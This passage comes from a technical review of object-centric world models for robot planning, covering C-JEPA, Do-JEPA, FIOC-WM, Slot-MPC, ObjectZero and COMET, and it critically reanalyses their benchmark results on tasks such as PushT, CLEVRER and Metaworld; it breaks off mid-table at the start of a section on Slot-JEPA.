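Nam and colleagues also prove a theorem about this objective. Let $V$ be everything the predictor can see when slot $z^i_t$ is hidden. They define the slot's influence neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$ as the smallest part of $V$ that gives the same probability distribution for the slot as all of $V$. The best possible prediction is then

$$\hat z^{i*}_t = \mathbb{E}\big[z^i_t \mid V\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[z^i_t \mid \mathcal{N}_t(i)\big],$$

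and a predictor that ignores information in the neighbourhood cannot reach the lowest possible error. The first equality is the standard fact that the mean minimises expected squared error, and the second follows from the definition. The claim about ignored information is slightly too strong. Squared error depends only on the mean, so a variable that affects only the spread of the slot's possible values belongs to the neighbourhood, yet ignoring it costs nothing.

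The theorem doesn't show that the neighbourhood consists of causes. If training hides the pusher instead of the block, the block's movement reveals where the pusher went, so the block belongs to the pusher's neighbourhood even though the pusher moved the block. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe neighbourhoods as sets that suffice for prediction, and they use "causal" for dependencies that run from past to future states and stay stable under masking. They leave a test on data with known causal graphs to future work.

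The neighbourhood also does not have to include any other object. For an object that never moves, the first frame is enough. The theorem also assumes that each slot represents one coherent object, a condition that the VideoSAUR slots on PushT do not meet.

### Results on PushT and CLEVRER

Nam and colleagues compared four world models on PushT, all using the same frozen DINOv2 features and the same CEM planner. Three of them also share the same slots and differ only in the predictor and how it is trained.

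| Model | Vectors per frame | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, patches | 196 of 384 numbers | 91.33% |
| Slots with DINO-WM's predictor | 6 of 128 numbers | 60.67% |
| Slots with joint-embedding prediction | 6 of 128 numbers | 76.00% |
| C-JEPA, the same with one slot hidden in training | 6 of 128 numbers | 88.67% |

Switching from patches to slots lowered the success rate by 31 percentage points. Predicting all the frames jointly rather than one at a time recovered 15 of them, and masking recovered another 13. The remaining gap to patches is only 4 of the 150 episodes run across three seeds. C-JEPA planned 50 episodes on one graphics processor in 673 seconds, more than 8 times as fast as DINO-WM, which took 5,763 seconds.

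The gain may not depend on hiding whole objects. When Nam and colleagues hid a quarter of the vectors at random, which often leaves the same object visible in a neighbouring frame, success reached 84.67%, which gave two thirds of the improvement that came from hiding one object. With half the vectors hidden, random masking did slightly better than object masking (84.00% against 82.67%). Hiding contiguous blocks of vectors across slots and time did much worse, with 55.33% success when a quarter were hidden and 5.33% when half were.

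The reasoning tests use the CLEVRER videos of colliding solids. C-JEPA extends each video by 32 frames, and a separate network, ALOE, learns to answer questions from the resulting slots. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if a particular object had been absent. The table gives the share of these questions answered correctly with each of the two encoders that Nam and colleagues tried.

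| Slots hidden in training, out of 7 | VideoSAUR slots | SAVi slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.68% | 41.10% |
| 1 | 49.67% | 43.13% |
| 2 | 50.25% | 60.19% |
| 3 | 63.60% | 43.77% |
| 4 | 68.81% | 34.06% |

With VideoSAUR slots, masking adds up to 21 points on counterfactual questions, but less than 7 points on all questions together (82.79% to 89.40%). With SAVi slots, the gain peaks at two masked objects, and masking four is worse than masking none, so the best amount of masking depends on the encoder. At its best setting with SAVi slots, C-JEPA beats SlotFormer (47.29%) and OCVP-Seq (56.06%), which has separate attention layers for an object's own motion and for interactions. Both of these models train on SAVi slots with a reconstruction loss, which C-JEPA does not use. When Nam and colleagues removed that loss from SlotFormer, its score fell to 11.10%.

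Random and block masking did as well as object masking on the counterfactual questions, with best scores of 68.88% and 69.81%. Object masking led only on questions about what happens next, by about 4 points. To answer the counterfactual questions, ALOE uses the slots from the actual video and learns from answered questions to infer what would have happened. C-JEPA does not predict a version of the video with the object removed, so the test involves less than the word "counterfactual" suggests.

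### Whether good slots need masking

Nazirjonov and colleagues suspected that masking and proprioception only make up for poor slots in models like theirs, which builds on C-JEPA. They trained predictors on VideoSAUR slots and on SlotContrast slots, which isolate the objects far better. For each encoder, they hid zero, one or two slots during training, with and without proprioception. The table gives success rates on PushT over three seeds with 50 goals each.

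| Slots | Proprioception | None hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| SlotContrast | no | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| VideoSAUR | yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
| VideoSAUR | no | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |

Their results reproduce C-JEPA's gain. On VideoSAUR slots with proprioception, masking one slot raises success by 12 points, close to the 13 that Nam and colleagues measured. But SlotContrast slots reach 84.7% without masking or proprioception, which matches the best VideoSAUR result within the noise. In the other three rows masking lowers success, and the drop is steep without proprioception.

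If masking taught the predictor how objects interact, it should also help when the predictor has only the slots. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the predictor uses proprioception as a shortcut. In PushT this input is four numbers that describe the pusher, so when training hides the pusher's slot, the predictor can fill it in from those numbers without modelling contact. The VideoSAUR results are consistent with this. Adding proprioception without masking made little difference (73.3% against 74.7%), so the predictor apparently made little use of it until masking was added. Precise information about the pusher helps more when the slots describe the pusher badly.

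The comparison between encoders is confounded because the SlotContrast slots came from the newer DINOv3 features and the VideoSAUR slots from DINOv2, but this doesn't affect comparisons within a row. The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. PushT has only two moving objects, so there is only one interaction to learn. On OGBench-Cube, which has one cube and one arm, SlotContrast slots gave 72.7% without masking and 70.0% with one slot hidden, a difference of 4 episodes. Masking did help on CLEVRER, where scenes have up to six objects. Neither group tested masking on a control task with several objects that push one another, where it has the best chance of helping.

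### Comparing two runs from the same moment

Masking changes what the predictor sees, but the targets still come from the same recording. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, change what happens. They save the full state of a simulator, including its random-number state, and run it forward twice. One run uses the chosen action $a$ and the other a reference action $a_\varnothing$, which usually means doing nothing. Everything else is identical, so the difference between the outcomes is the effect of the action. The effect loss trains the model to predict that difference:

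$$\Delta z = z^{a} - z^{a_\varnothing}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(\hat z^{a} - \hat z^{a_\varnothing}) - \Delta z\big\|^2.$$

Suppose a rolling ball moves 4 centimetres in the next step on its own, or 6 if nudged. A predictor that ignores the nudge accounts for two thirds of the 6 centimetres but none of the 2 that the nudge added. Subtracting one run from the other removes anything they share, such as the ball's existing momentum or an irrelevant background pattern.

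When the slots match the objects, Resani and Shi add further losses. The support loss trains the model to send the action into the slot that responds immediately. A propagation loss uses the order in which the other slots respond to learn which objects pass the effect on. Other losses penalise predicted effects on things that did not respond, or predicted effects that change when only the background does. In most experiments the important comparison is with a control that trains on both runs as ordinary examples but never on their difference, so a gain over it can't come from having seen more data.

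Resani and Shi first used a synthetic system with a known answer. Four objects form a ring in which each pushes the next, and three further variables are irrelevant. The action is a push near one of the objects, but it doesn't specify which object is the target. The irrelevant variables have a correlation of 0.95 with the action in training, and this correlation is reversed in the test.

| Model | Prediction error | Effect error | Correct target |
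|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, every slot receives the action | 0.00314 | 0.0015 | no such output |
| The same, with effect loss | 0.00267 | 0.00035 | no such output |
| Model picks one slot for the action | 0.00870 | 0.011 | 0% |
| The same, with effect loss | 0.00855 | 0.010 | 0% |
| The same, with effect and support losses | 0.00343 | 0.00093 | 99.95% |

The model in the second row has the lowest prediction and effect errors, but it does not represent where the action enters. The models that had to pick a slot picked an irrelevant variable every time until they were trained with the support loss, which supplies the correct slot. Resani and Shi also sharpened the softmax that picks the slot when they added this loss, which may explain part of the jump to 99.95%. The table comes from a single seed.

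Prediction error also did not reflect whether a model had recovered the order in which effects spread. In a second synthetic system, Resani and Shi recorded progressively fewer intermediate stages. The F1 score for recovering which object directly affects which (1 is perfect) fell from 0.999 to 0.337, while prediction error stayed between 0.0103 and 0.0105.

These experiments show that a model can predict with low error without identifying where an action enters the system. They don't test whether an agent needs this information, because the synthetic systems involve no planning.

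### Effect prediction from images

For the tests on images, Resani and Shi mostly used LeWM's single vector instead of slots. They fine-tuned the released PushT model on 10,000 pairs of runs, with the block responding in half of them. Compared with the control, the effect loss lowered the error in predicted effects by 28.4% and the squared error in ordinary prediction by 39.7%.

The size of the gain depends on which actions the test contains. Resani and Shi built a second test with actions drawn independently from those of expert demonstrations, and the block responded in only 6.5% of the pairs. The effect error was 11.2% lower on this test, but almost all of that gain came from pairs in which the block did not move. In the pairs where it did, the predicted displacement in pixels was about 3% worse than the control's. When they trained on whole stretches of expert movement instead, the displacement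 error was 13.5% lower on a test of the same kind. A planner tries many action sequences that no expert would produce, so gains that hold only near the training actions are of limited use to it.

In CausalWorld, a simulated task in which a robot finger pushes a block, training a model from scratch with the effect loss lowered the effect error by about 20% when the block's mass and friction changed. However, the model's ordinary prediction error was 51% to 53% higher than the control's. Adding the effect loss to an already trained model avoided this increase and still lowered the effect error by about 13%.

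In one test that did use slots, Resani and Shi kept C-JEPA's slots frozen and added a misleading pattern to the border of each PushT image. The pattern varied with the block's position relative to the pusher during training, and the test reversed this link.

| Training | Error in block position | Error in effect on block |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, reimplemented from C-JEPA | 39.0 pixels | 20.3 pixels |
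| Do-JEPA | 27.2 pixels | 17.9 pixels |
| Control with the same simulator runs | 24.9 pixels | 16.8 pixels |

Do-JEPA beats masking, but a control that uses the additional simulator runs without comparing them beats both, so the advantage over masking comes from the runs and not from the comparison. In a smaller screening experiment with one seed, a slot model had a position error of 36.7 pixels without masking and 40.4 with it. This is consistent with the conclusion of Nazirjonov and colleagues that masking adds little by itself, although C-JEPA's gain was in planning and these are prediction errors.

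### Better effect prediction without better planning

Resani and Shi also tested whether the effect loss improves planning, and this study most directly addresses whether better prediction gives better control. They ran 50 episodes of PushT, planning with LeWM's usual CEM search. The effect errors in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Version of LeWM | Effect error, control | Effect error, with effect loss | Success, control | Success, with effect loss |
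|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned throughout | 0.2145 | 0.1522 | 58% | 54% |
| Fine-tuned with a frozen encoder | 0.2998 | 0.2889 | 36% | 36% |
| Frozen, with a small added correction | 0.6014 | 0.5701 | 94% | 94% |

The released model succeeded in 94% of episodes before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the effect loss lowered the effect error by 29% relative to the control, but planning success fell by 40 points. The effect loss did not cause the collapse, since the control lost 36 points, a difference of only 2 episodes. Both models had trained on the paired runs, in which proposed actions steer towards or away from the block. Fine-tuning on expert data alone kept success at 94%, so the paired data are the more likely cause. The collapse also occurred with a frozen encoder, so the damage was in the predictor. Even small changes to the predictor could lower success. One adapted model's one-step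 predictions were almost identical to the original's (a cosine similarity of 0.9994), but its success rate was 10 points lower.

The last row keeps the original predictor $F$ frozen and adds a correction that vanishes when the agent does nothing:

$$F_{\text{new}}(z,a) = F(z,a) + g(h_a) - g(h_{a_\varnothing}).$$

Here $h_a$ denotes the predictor's internal features under action $a$, and $g$ is a small learned linear map. Training also penalised five-step rollouts that departed from the original model's, and Resani and Shi accepted only versions whose rollout error was at most 1.2 times the original's. They introduced these three safeguards together, so it is unclear which one protected the planner. In a larger test of 600 episodes, the corrected model succeeded in 87.7% and the original in 87.8%, so planning did not improve even though the effect error was 5% to 6% lower than the control's.

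A better predictor may not improve control much on PushT. Jia and colleagues traced most of DINO-WM's failures there to the planner's search, and if the same is true of LeWM, predicting the effects of actions more accurately would not prevent many failures. The loss also compares single actions with doing nothing, while the planner ranks rollouts of five predicted steps that often differ only slightly. A benefit is more likely to appear on tasks where the model causes most failures, such as the Metaworld tasks that Jia and colleagues studied.

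The method also needs a simulator that can save and restore its exact state. On a real robot, the two attempts would start from slightly different positions and be affected by different noise, so the difference between their outcomes would no longer be due to the action alone.

### FIOC-WM: a graph of interactions

Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, put the interactions into the structure of the predictor. Their model, FIOC-WM, extracts slots from frozen pretrained features and splits each object's state into a constant part $c^i$, such as colour or mass, and a changing part $d^i_t$, such as position. Leaving out the noise terms, the changing part follows

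$$d^i_{t+1} = f_{\text{self}}(d^i_t, c^i, a_t) + \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_t(i)} f_{\text{inter}}(d^i_t, d^j_t, c^j).$$

This resembles the physics module of O2P2, except that the sum covers only $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$, the objects interacting with object $i$ at step $t$. FIOC-WM learns this interaction graph from data, and the graph changes from step to step.

The agent uses the graph to divide long tasks into interactions. To move a kettle to the stove, a high-level policy first selects an interaction between the arm and the kettle, then one between the kettle and the stove. A low-level policy finds the actions that produce each interaction, using either MPC or a learned policy.

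Feng and colleagues measured image prediction and success in the same environments, which few of these studies do. The table shows both measures for Fetch, where a robot arm pushes cubes and flips switches, and Libero, a set of household tasks. The success rates are for new combinations of object attributes such as colour and shape.

| Method | Fetch, LPIPS | Fetch, success | Libero, LPIPS | Libero, success |
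|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIOC-WM | 0.007 | 91% | 0.027 | 76% |
| EIT | 0.026 | 92% | 0.040 | 73% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.039 | 95% | 0.061 | 69% |
| DreamerV3 | 0.042 | 90% | 0.089 | 59% |

In Libero, the method with the lower image error always has the higher success rate. In Fetch, FIOC-WM's image error is a sixth of DreamerV3's, yet the two methods succeed equally often. TD-MPC2 succeeds more often than both, although Feng and colleagues write that FIOC-WM wins all the generalisation tests. Neither pattern is strong evidence, because every method nearly solves the Fetch tasks and the Libero success rates have standard deviations of 12 to 18 points. EIT also learns its policy without a world model, so its image error can't affect its success.

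FIOC-WM's lead is clearer when the agent must combine familiar skills in new ways. It succeeded in 81% of such episodes in Fetch, compared with 73% for EIT and 66% for DreamerV3. In a simulated kitchen, the rates were 73%, 65% and 59%.

Feng and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time in Libero. The full system succeeded in 81% of episodes on the training task. Success fell to 77% without the split into constant and changing parts, to 63% with every object connected to every other at all times, and to 58% without the high-level policy. The 18-point drop with the fully connected graph doesn't necessarily come from worse predictions, because the high-level policy also chooses its subgoals from the graph. Keeping the learned graph for choosing subgoals and using the fully connected one only for prediction would separate the effect on prediction from the effect on subgoal choice.

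## Searching for actions at decision time: Slot-MPC and ObjectZero

Better effect predictions did not help LeWM plan on PushT, where the search may cause more failures than the model does. Two object-centric systems change the search. Slot-MPC, by Spieler and colleagues, starts from a plan proposed by a policy trained by imitation and improves it by gradient descent through a slot model. ObjectZero grows a tree of possible futures in which every state is a set of slots.

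### How Slot-MPC builds a plan

Slot-MPC learns its parts in three stages, none of which uses rewards:

1. SAVi learns to divide images into four slots from 9,000 recordings of a robot arm moving at random.
2. With SAVi fixed, a transformer learns from the same recordings to predict the next slots from the past slots and actions. Its loss adds the error in the predicted slots to the error in the images decoded from them.
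3. A policy network learns to copy an expert. It takes the slots of the current image and outputs one action, and training reduces the squared difference from the expert's action. It had 200 demonstrations per task in Metaworld and 1,800 in robosuite, a second simulator for robot arms.

To act, Slot-MPC encodes the current image and the policy chooses an action. The transformer predicts the next slots, the policy chooses an action for those, and so on for 8 steps (15 on one task). Gradient descent then adjusts all the actions in this plan three times to bring the final predicted slots closer to the slots of the goal image. The robot carries out only the first action and then plans again.

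Slot-MPC takes the idea of refining a policy's plans from *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026). *Dream-MPC* improved a few plans from a policy by following the gradient of learned rewards and values, and it could outperform sampling-based planners on 24 control tasks. Slot-MPC refines a single plan and uses the distance to the goal image instead of rewards.

Three adjustments with a step size of 0.001 can't move a plan far. To shift one action by 0.1, the cost function's slope with respect to that action would have to average about 33. The plan therefore stays close to what the expert would have done. This keeps it away from the model's worst errors but also limits how much planning can improve it.

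### Results on four robot tasks

In the two Metaworld test tasks, the arm presses a button or pulls a lever. In the two robosuite tasks, it stacks one cube on another (Stack) or places a square nut on a peg (Square). Positions vary between episodes. The agent receives only images, and the goal image shows the finished task. The table gives success rates over 50 episodes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

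| Method | Button Press | Lever Pull | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64% (50–76) | 52% (39–65) | 42% (29–56) | 22% (13–35) |
| DreamerV3 | 64% (50–76) | 56% (42–69) | 30% (19–44) | 0% (0–7) |
| Behaviour cloning with a goal image | 54% (40–67) | 10% (4–21) | 30% (19–44) | 0% (0–7) |
| DINO-WM | 0% (0–7) | 0% (0–7) | 0% (0–7) | 0% (0–7) |

Slot-MPC and DreamerV3 are level on the Metaworld tasks. On Stack, Slot-MPC leads by 6 episodes out of 50, which could easily be chance. Slot-MPC clearly beats every other method only on Square, where it succeeds 11 times and the others never succeed.

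DreamerV3 learned from rewards while acting, for 1 million steps in Metaworld and 5 million in robosuite, but unlike Slot-MPC, which had no rewards, it saw no demonstrations. On Square, an untrained agent would rarely pick up the nut by accident, so demonstrations probably help more than a reward signal, and the result there may have little to do with slots.

### What planning adds and what slots add

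Spieler and colleagues removed the parts of Slot-MPC one at a time.

| Version | Button Press | Lever Pull | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Copied policy alone, no planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| One vector per image instead of slots | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
| No copied policy, planning starts from zero actions | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| MPPI instead of gradient descent | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

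Planning raises the copied policy's success rate by 6 points on Stack and 4 on Square, the two robosuite tasks, and adds nothing on the Metaworld tasks. Over all four tasks that is 5 more successes in 200 episodes. The 3 extra successes on Stack and 2 on Square are well within the noise, although Spieler and colleagues call the improvement on robosuite notable.

Slots add much more, 22 points on Stack and 18 on Square, or 23 successes over the four tasks. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. But the version without slots replaces the encoder for the whole system, so the policy also has to work from a single vector. The copied policy with slots and no planning succeeds in 36% of Stack episodes, while the version without slots succeeds in 20% even with planning. Most of the benefit of slots therefore seems to come through the policy, which learns to copy an expert more easily when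 the cubes have separate vectors. Training the copied policy on the single vector and running it without planning would show how much of the benefit comes from the world model.

Without a policy copied from demonstrations, Slot-MPC's gradient descent never stacks a cube or places a nut. The world model would carry over to a new task in the same environment, but Slot-MPC needs new demonstrations to train a new policy for every hard task.

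In the Metaworld failures, the arm often moves to a position that looks right but doesn't press the button all the way, or slips off the lever. Spieler and colleagues suggest adding proprioception or intermediate goals. A nearly pressed button looks almost the same as a fully pressed one, so the distance to the goal slots probably changes very little during the movement that decides success.

The choice of goal cost also matters. Using cosine similarity instead of squared distance left success rates the same to within one episode, but comparing the slots' masks, which show where each object is in the image, gave 58%, 50%, 30% and 10% on the four tasks. All four are below the copied policy's own rates, so planning with this cost was slightly worse than not planning. Spieler and colleagues explain that large objects and the background dominate a mask-based cost.

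Jia and colleagues found a similar limit to planning from demonstrations with DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which have no slots. They looked up recorded stretches of movement whose start and end matched the agent's current and goal positions. They either used these stretches as starting plans for CEM, or averaged the 30 closest and carried out the average without using the model.

| Tasks | CEM started from demonstrations, DINO-WM | The same, JEPA-WM | Average of demonstrations, no model |
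|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 80 of 96 | 79 of 96 | 44 of 96 |
| Metaworld | 100 of 168 | 102 of 168 | 127 of 168 |

Planning almost doubles the success of plain copying on PushT, where the models rank plans well, but does worse than copying on Metaworld, where they rank plans badly. Most of copying's lead on Metaworld comes from placing the hand correctly, and the lead could be due to chance if only the object's final position counts. Spieler and colleagues tested Slot-MPC only on robot-arm tasks, so their experiments do not include the kind of task where planning has added the most to demonstrations.

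### Gradient descent against sampling

MPPI did far worse than gradient descent with the same slots and predictor, although both used the copied policy. MPPI tests 64 plans per round, 16 of them from the copied policy, and keeps the 16 with the lowest cost. If the policy's plans had received the lowest costs, MPPI would have behaved roughly like the policy, which presses the button in 64% of episodes. MPPI pressed it in 4%, so the model probably gave some of the randomly sampled plans a lower cost than the policy's expert-like ones.

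Spieler and colleagues suspect that MPPI runs the predictor on situations unlike its training data. This can't be the full explanation, because the predictor learned from random movement, and random plans resemble that movement more than an expert's plans do. But a random plan rarely touches the button, so the costs of most random plans differ only because of where the arm ends up and the model's errors. MPPI also planned 15 steps ahead on every task, while gradient descent planned only 8 steps ahead on three of them, so MPPI's rollouts had more time to drift.

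Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, where both planners started from random plans in DINO-WM. On PushT, gradient descent succeeded in 76% of episodes and CEM in 92%. In a maze, both planners lowered the predicted distance to the goal, but only CEM lowered the real distance.

They tried two ways of training the model further. In one, they ran the planner's own plans in the simulator and trained the model on the outcomes. That left success unchanged on PushT and Wall, so a lack of data near the planner's plans was not the main problem there. In the other, called adversarial world modelling, they changed each recorded state and action slightly in the direction that most increased the model's error, and trained the model to still predict the correct next state. This made the cost change more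 smoothly as the actions changed, which removed many of the poor plans where gradient descent got stuck.

| Task | Gradient descent | Gradient descent after adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Maze | 68% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 42% | 76% | 66% |

Gradient descent achieved this in about a tenth of CEM's time. Slot-MPC avoids the same trouble by starting close to a good plan. Both remedies suggest that gradient planning's poor reputation comes from poor starting points and rough cost functions rather than from following gradients. Adversarial training changes only state and action vectors, so it would also work on slots.

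Gradient descent also makes planning much faster. Slot-MPC takes 0.42 seconds per decision and DINO-WM takes 144, so an episode of 100 decisions would take 42 seconds with Slot-MPC and four hours with DINO-WM. DINO-WM's time depends heavily on the size of its search. Zhou and colleagues measured 53 seconds on the same type of processor with 1,000 plans per decision. Even Slot-MPC can make only about two decisions per second, which is slow for a robot that has to react to a slipping object.

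### Why DINO-WM scores zero here but 90% on PushT

The goals are much further away than on PushT, where the planner can reach every goal image within 25 steps. Here the goal image shows the end of a full episode, beyond the end of any plan the planner considers. Jia and colleagues describe the same problem in the official Metaworld test, where the goal lies 100 steps ahead and plans cover 6. No plan can reach the goal, so the planner can't use the predicted distance to it to tell a good first move from a bad one. In the 44 failures they examined, the model never ranked the expert's first 30 actions above the plans CEM had tried.

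Spieler and colleagues also tested both systems with goals 25 steps away, as Zhou and colleagues did, and tested DINO-WM with goals 50 steps away. In these tests, success means that the simulator's state ends close enough to the goal state, so these success rates are not comparable with those for full episodes.

| Method | Button Press | Lever Pull | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC, 25 steps | 80% | 86% | 38% | 18% |
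| DINO-WM, 25 steps | 56% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| DINO-WM, 50 steps | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Much of DINO-WM's failure on Button Press comes from the distance to the goal, but the model can't stack cubes even when the goal is near. With Button Press goals 50 steps away, one of its decoded rollouts shows the arm pressing the button, while the real arm passes too far to the right. Testing more plans and running more rounds of search did not help.

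DINO-WM also had no proprioceptive input in these tests. On PushT it normally receives the pusher's position. Without that input, it scored 74% in Maes and colleagues' comparison, and Terver and colleagues also found a large drop.

The training data for the robot-arm tasks were also less suitable. DINO-WM learned them from random movement, whereas its PushT data were based on expert demonstrations and are full of useful pushes. Random data were enough for the maze and for Wall, where DINO-WM succeeded in 98% and 96% of episodes. But a ball moving at random for long enough visits most of a maze, while a robot arm almost never stacks one cube on another by chance. Zhou and colleagues list the need for data that cover enough states and actions as a limitation.

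Spieler and colleagues argue that the zeros arise because a model without objects needs broader data than a slot model. Their experiments can't confirm this, because DINO-WM doesn't start from a copied policy as Slot-MPC does. Without its policy, Slot-MPC also scores zero on Stack and Square. On the Metaworld tasks, it scores 32% and 18% without the policy when it plans by gradient descent, but 4% with a sampling planner even when the policy helps. A fair comparison would start DINO-WM from the same copied policy.

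### One step of tree search over slots

A goal cost scores only the final state of a plan, so it gives little guidance when the goal is far off. Monte Carlo tree search instead simulates many short futures, adds up the predicted rewards along each, and uses a learned value function to estimate the rewards beyond the last simulated state. This requires the agent to learn from reward and to be retrained for each new task.

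Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, applied this search to slots in a system called ObjectZero. They started from EfficientZeroV2, a tree-search algorithm whose networks process the image as a whole, and replaced those networks. A frozen encoder, pretrained on images from random behaviour, supplies the slots. Graph neural networks predict how they change:

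$$\hat s^{\,i}_{t+1} = \mathrm{node}\Big(s^i_t,\; a_t,\; \sum_{j\neq i} \mathrm{edge}(s^i_t, s^j_t, a_t)\Big).$$

The edge network computes the effect of slot $j$ on slot $i$, and the node network combines the sum of these effects with slot $i$'s state and the action $a_t$. O2P2 used nearly the same structure to predict where blocks would land. Three similar networks estimate the reward, the value of a state and a policy. Each adds up its outputs for all slots, so slot order does not affect the result.

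One decision in ObjectZero takes five steps:

1. The encoder turns the current image into slots, which become the root of the tree.
2. The policy proposes several candidate actions, along with some from a broader distribution in case the policy is wrong.
3. For each candidate, the graph network predicts the next slots and the reward. The simulation then goes further down the tree, choosing promising actions, until it reaches a state that it has not visited before.
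4. The value network estimates the future reward from that state, and the search uses the total to update the score of the candidate.
5. The search drops the worse half of the candidates, spends more simulations on the rest, and repeats until one action is left.

With 4 candidates and 16 simulations, for example, each candidate gets 2 simulations in the first round, and the best two get 4 more each in the second. This rule, called Sequential Halving, saves computation by running fewer simulations for actions that look bad from the start. If a simulation predicts rewards of 0 and then 1, ends in a state worth 5, and uses a discount of 0.99, its return is $0 + 0.99 \times 1 + 0.99^2 \times 5 = 5.89$.

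The search also provides the training targets. The policy learns to choose the actions that the search rated highly, and the value network learns to predict the average return of the simulations. Early in training, and for old data, the value targets instead use rewards that the agent actually received, because the model's simulations are unreliable or out of date.

### What ObjectZero's results show

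Vakhitov and colleagues tested ObjectZero on two tasks, with three training runs each and 30 episodes per evaluation. In Object Reaching, a robot finger must touch a target object, and touching any other object first ends the episode without reward. In Block Lifting, a robot arm must raise a cube above a set height. They compared ObjectZero with six baselines. EfficientZeroV2 and DreamerV3 do not use object-centric representations, ROCA is an object-centric world model, and the other three, including the PPO agent of Yoon and colleagues, learn a policy from slots without a world model.

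On Object Reaching, ObjectZero learned faster than every other agent except EfficientZeroV2, which was about as fast. On Block Lifting, it did better than the three agents without a world model, slightly better than DreamerV3 and ROCA, and about as well as EfficientZeroV2. The paper gives learning curves but no table of final scores, so small differences are hard to judge.

EfficientZeroV2 is the most informative baseline because ObjectZero uses its code, its search and nearly all its settings. Comparing the two is therefore close to an ablation of the object-centric representation. ObjectZero showed no clear gain, even though it also had the advantage of an encoder pretrained on 1 million images for Object Reaching and 300,000 for Block Lifting. Slots might be expected to help in Object Reaching, since the agent has to tell a target from similar objects.

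The graph network also needs more computation as scenes contain more objects. It computes one effect per step for each ordered pair of slots, which makes 20 effects with 5 slots and 90 with 10. Tree search repeats this for every simulation.

### The causal successor, COMET

In June 2026, Vakhitov and colleagues replaced the graph network with a transformer in a successor called COMET. COMET extends UniZero, a tree-search system that represents each image as a single vector. It runs 50 simulations per decision and, when actions are continuous, considers 20 sampled actions.

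The main difficulty was getting the action into the prediction. UniZero passes one action vector through the transformer and predicts the next state from the output. With slots, that one vector would have to encode the future of every object, and versions built this way performed poorly. COMET instead attaches a copy of the action to each slot and passes every pair through the same small network. This gives the arm and the cube separate representations of an action such as "move left", so the transformer can learn that the action affects the arm directly and the cube only on contact.

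The policy and value networks use STICA's causal attention, which gives each slot a relevance weight. The policy learns from how often the search tried each action. COMET raises these visit counts to the fourth power before turning them into probabilities, so the policy learns mostly from the action tried most often. For example, counts of 25, 15 and 10 become 87%, 11% and 2%, rather than the 50%, 30% and 20% they would be without this step.

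The tests cover eight tasks: the five in Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, including Object Reaching, plus Block Lifting, pushing a cube to a marker, and a shooting game in which monsters approach the player. The baselines are UniZero, the PPO agent with slots, an object-centric version of Dreamer called OCDreamer, and, on the three tasks with continuous actions, SOLD. To combine the tasks, Vakhitov and colleagues divided each score by the highest that any method reached on that task at any time, then averaged the results. COMET had the highest average early in training, which suggests that it learns faster but not that its final agent is better.

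Its results on individual tasks are mixed:

| Tasks | COMET compared with the baselines |
|---|---|
| Object comparison, property comparison | Learns faster and ends higher |
| Pushing a square to a corner, shooting game | About the same |
| Block Lifting, pushing a cube | Moderate, behind OCDreamer |

Slots again help most when the agent has to compare objects and least when it has to move them, as in the experiments of Yoon and colleagues and with SOLD. Nishimoto and Matsubara left out the two comparison tasks because they considered them unsuitable for causal attention, but COMET does best on those tasks. The relevance weights may not explain this result. In one property-comparison example, the value network gave the agent and the target the wrong weights relative to the other objects. In the shooting game, it gave a high weight to a piece of background.

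The weak results with cubes probably come from the encoder, which sometimes puts the cube and the background in the same slot. For the cube-pushing task, the encoder was SlotContrast without its contrastive loss, the component that improved slot quality most in Manasyan and colleagues' tests.

Contact between objects also causes errors. In a rollout of the square-pushing task, COMET's predictions were correct until the objects came close together, then became wrong. The encoder's slots for the real images became inconsistent at the same moment. The predictor trains on those slots, so its targets are least reliable when objects touch. OCDreamer did better on both cube tasks, which Vakhitov and colleagues take as a sign that it tolerates faulty slots better.

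## Measuring progress towards the goal: Slot-JEPA

Tree search can add up predicted rewards on the way to a goal, but a planner that works from a goal image has only the goal cost. If that cost doesn't fall as the agent gets closer, the planner can't find the right direction, however accurate its predictor is.

Robotics researchers faced this problem before object-centric world models existed. In *Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections*, by Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2017), a robot planned how to push objects by predicting video. A user marked a pixel on an object and its goal position. An earlier cost function used the predicted probability that the pixel would land exactly on its goal, which is close to zero for nearly every plan when the goal is far away. Ebert and colleagues replaced this with the expected distance to the goal. With the same predictor, the average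 final distance on objects seen in training fell from 25.9 to 9.2 pixels, in images 64 pixels wide. A newer predictor that could track hidden objects reached 13.0 pixels with the new cost function, so on this test changing the cost function mattered more than changing the predictor.

### Accurate predictions with a flat cost

The squared distance that Zhou and colleagues minimise in DINO-WM has a similar weakness. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studied this distance in a reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom, another name for the Wall task. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Prediction error does not explain the drop, because after 75 steps it was still only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead.

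Singh then encoded images of the agent at known positions and compared distances between the encodings with the real distances:

| Real distance (room units) | Mean distance between encodings |
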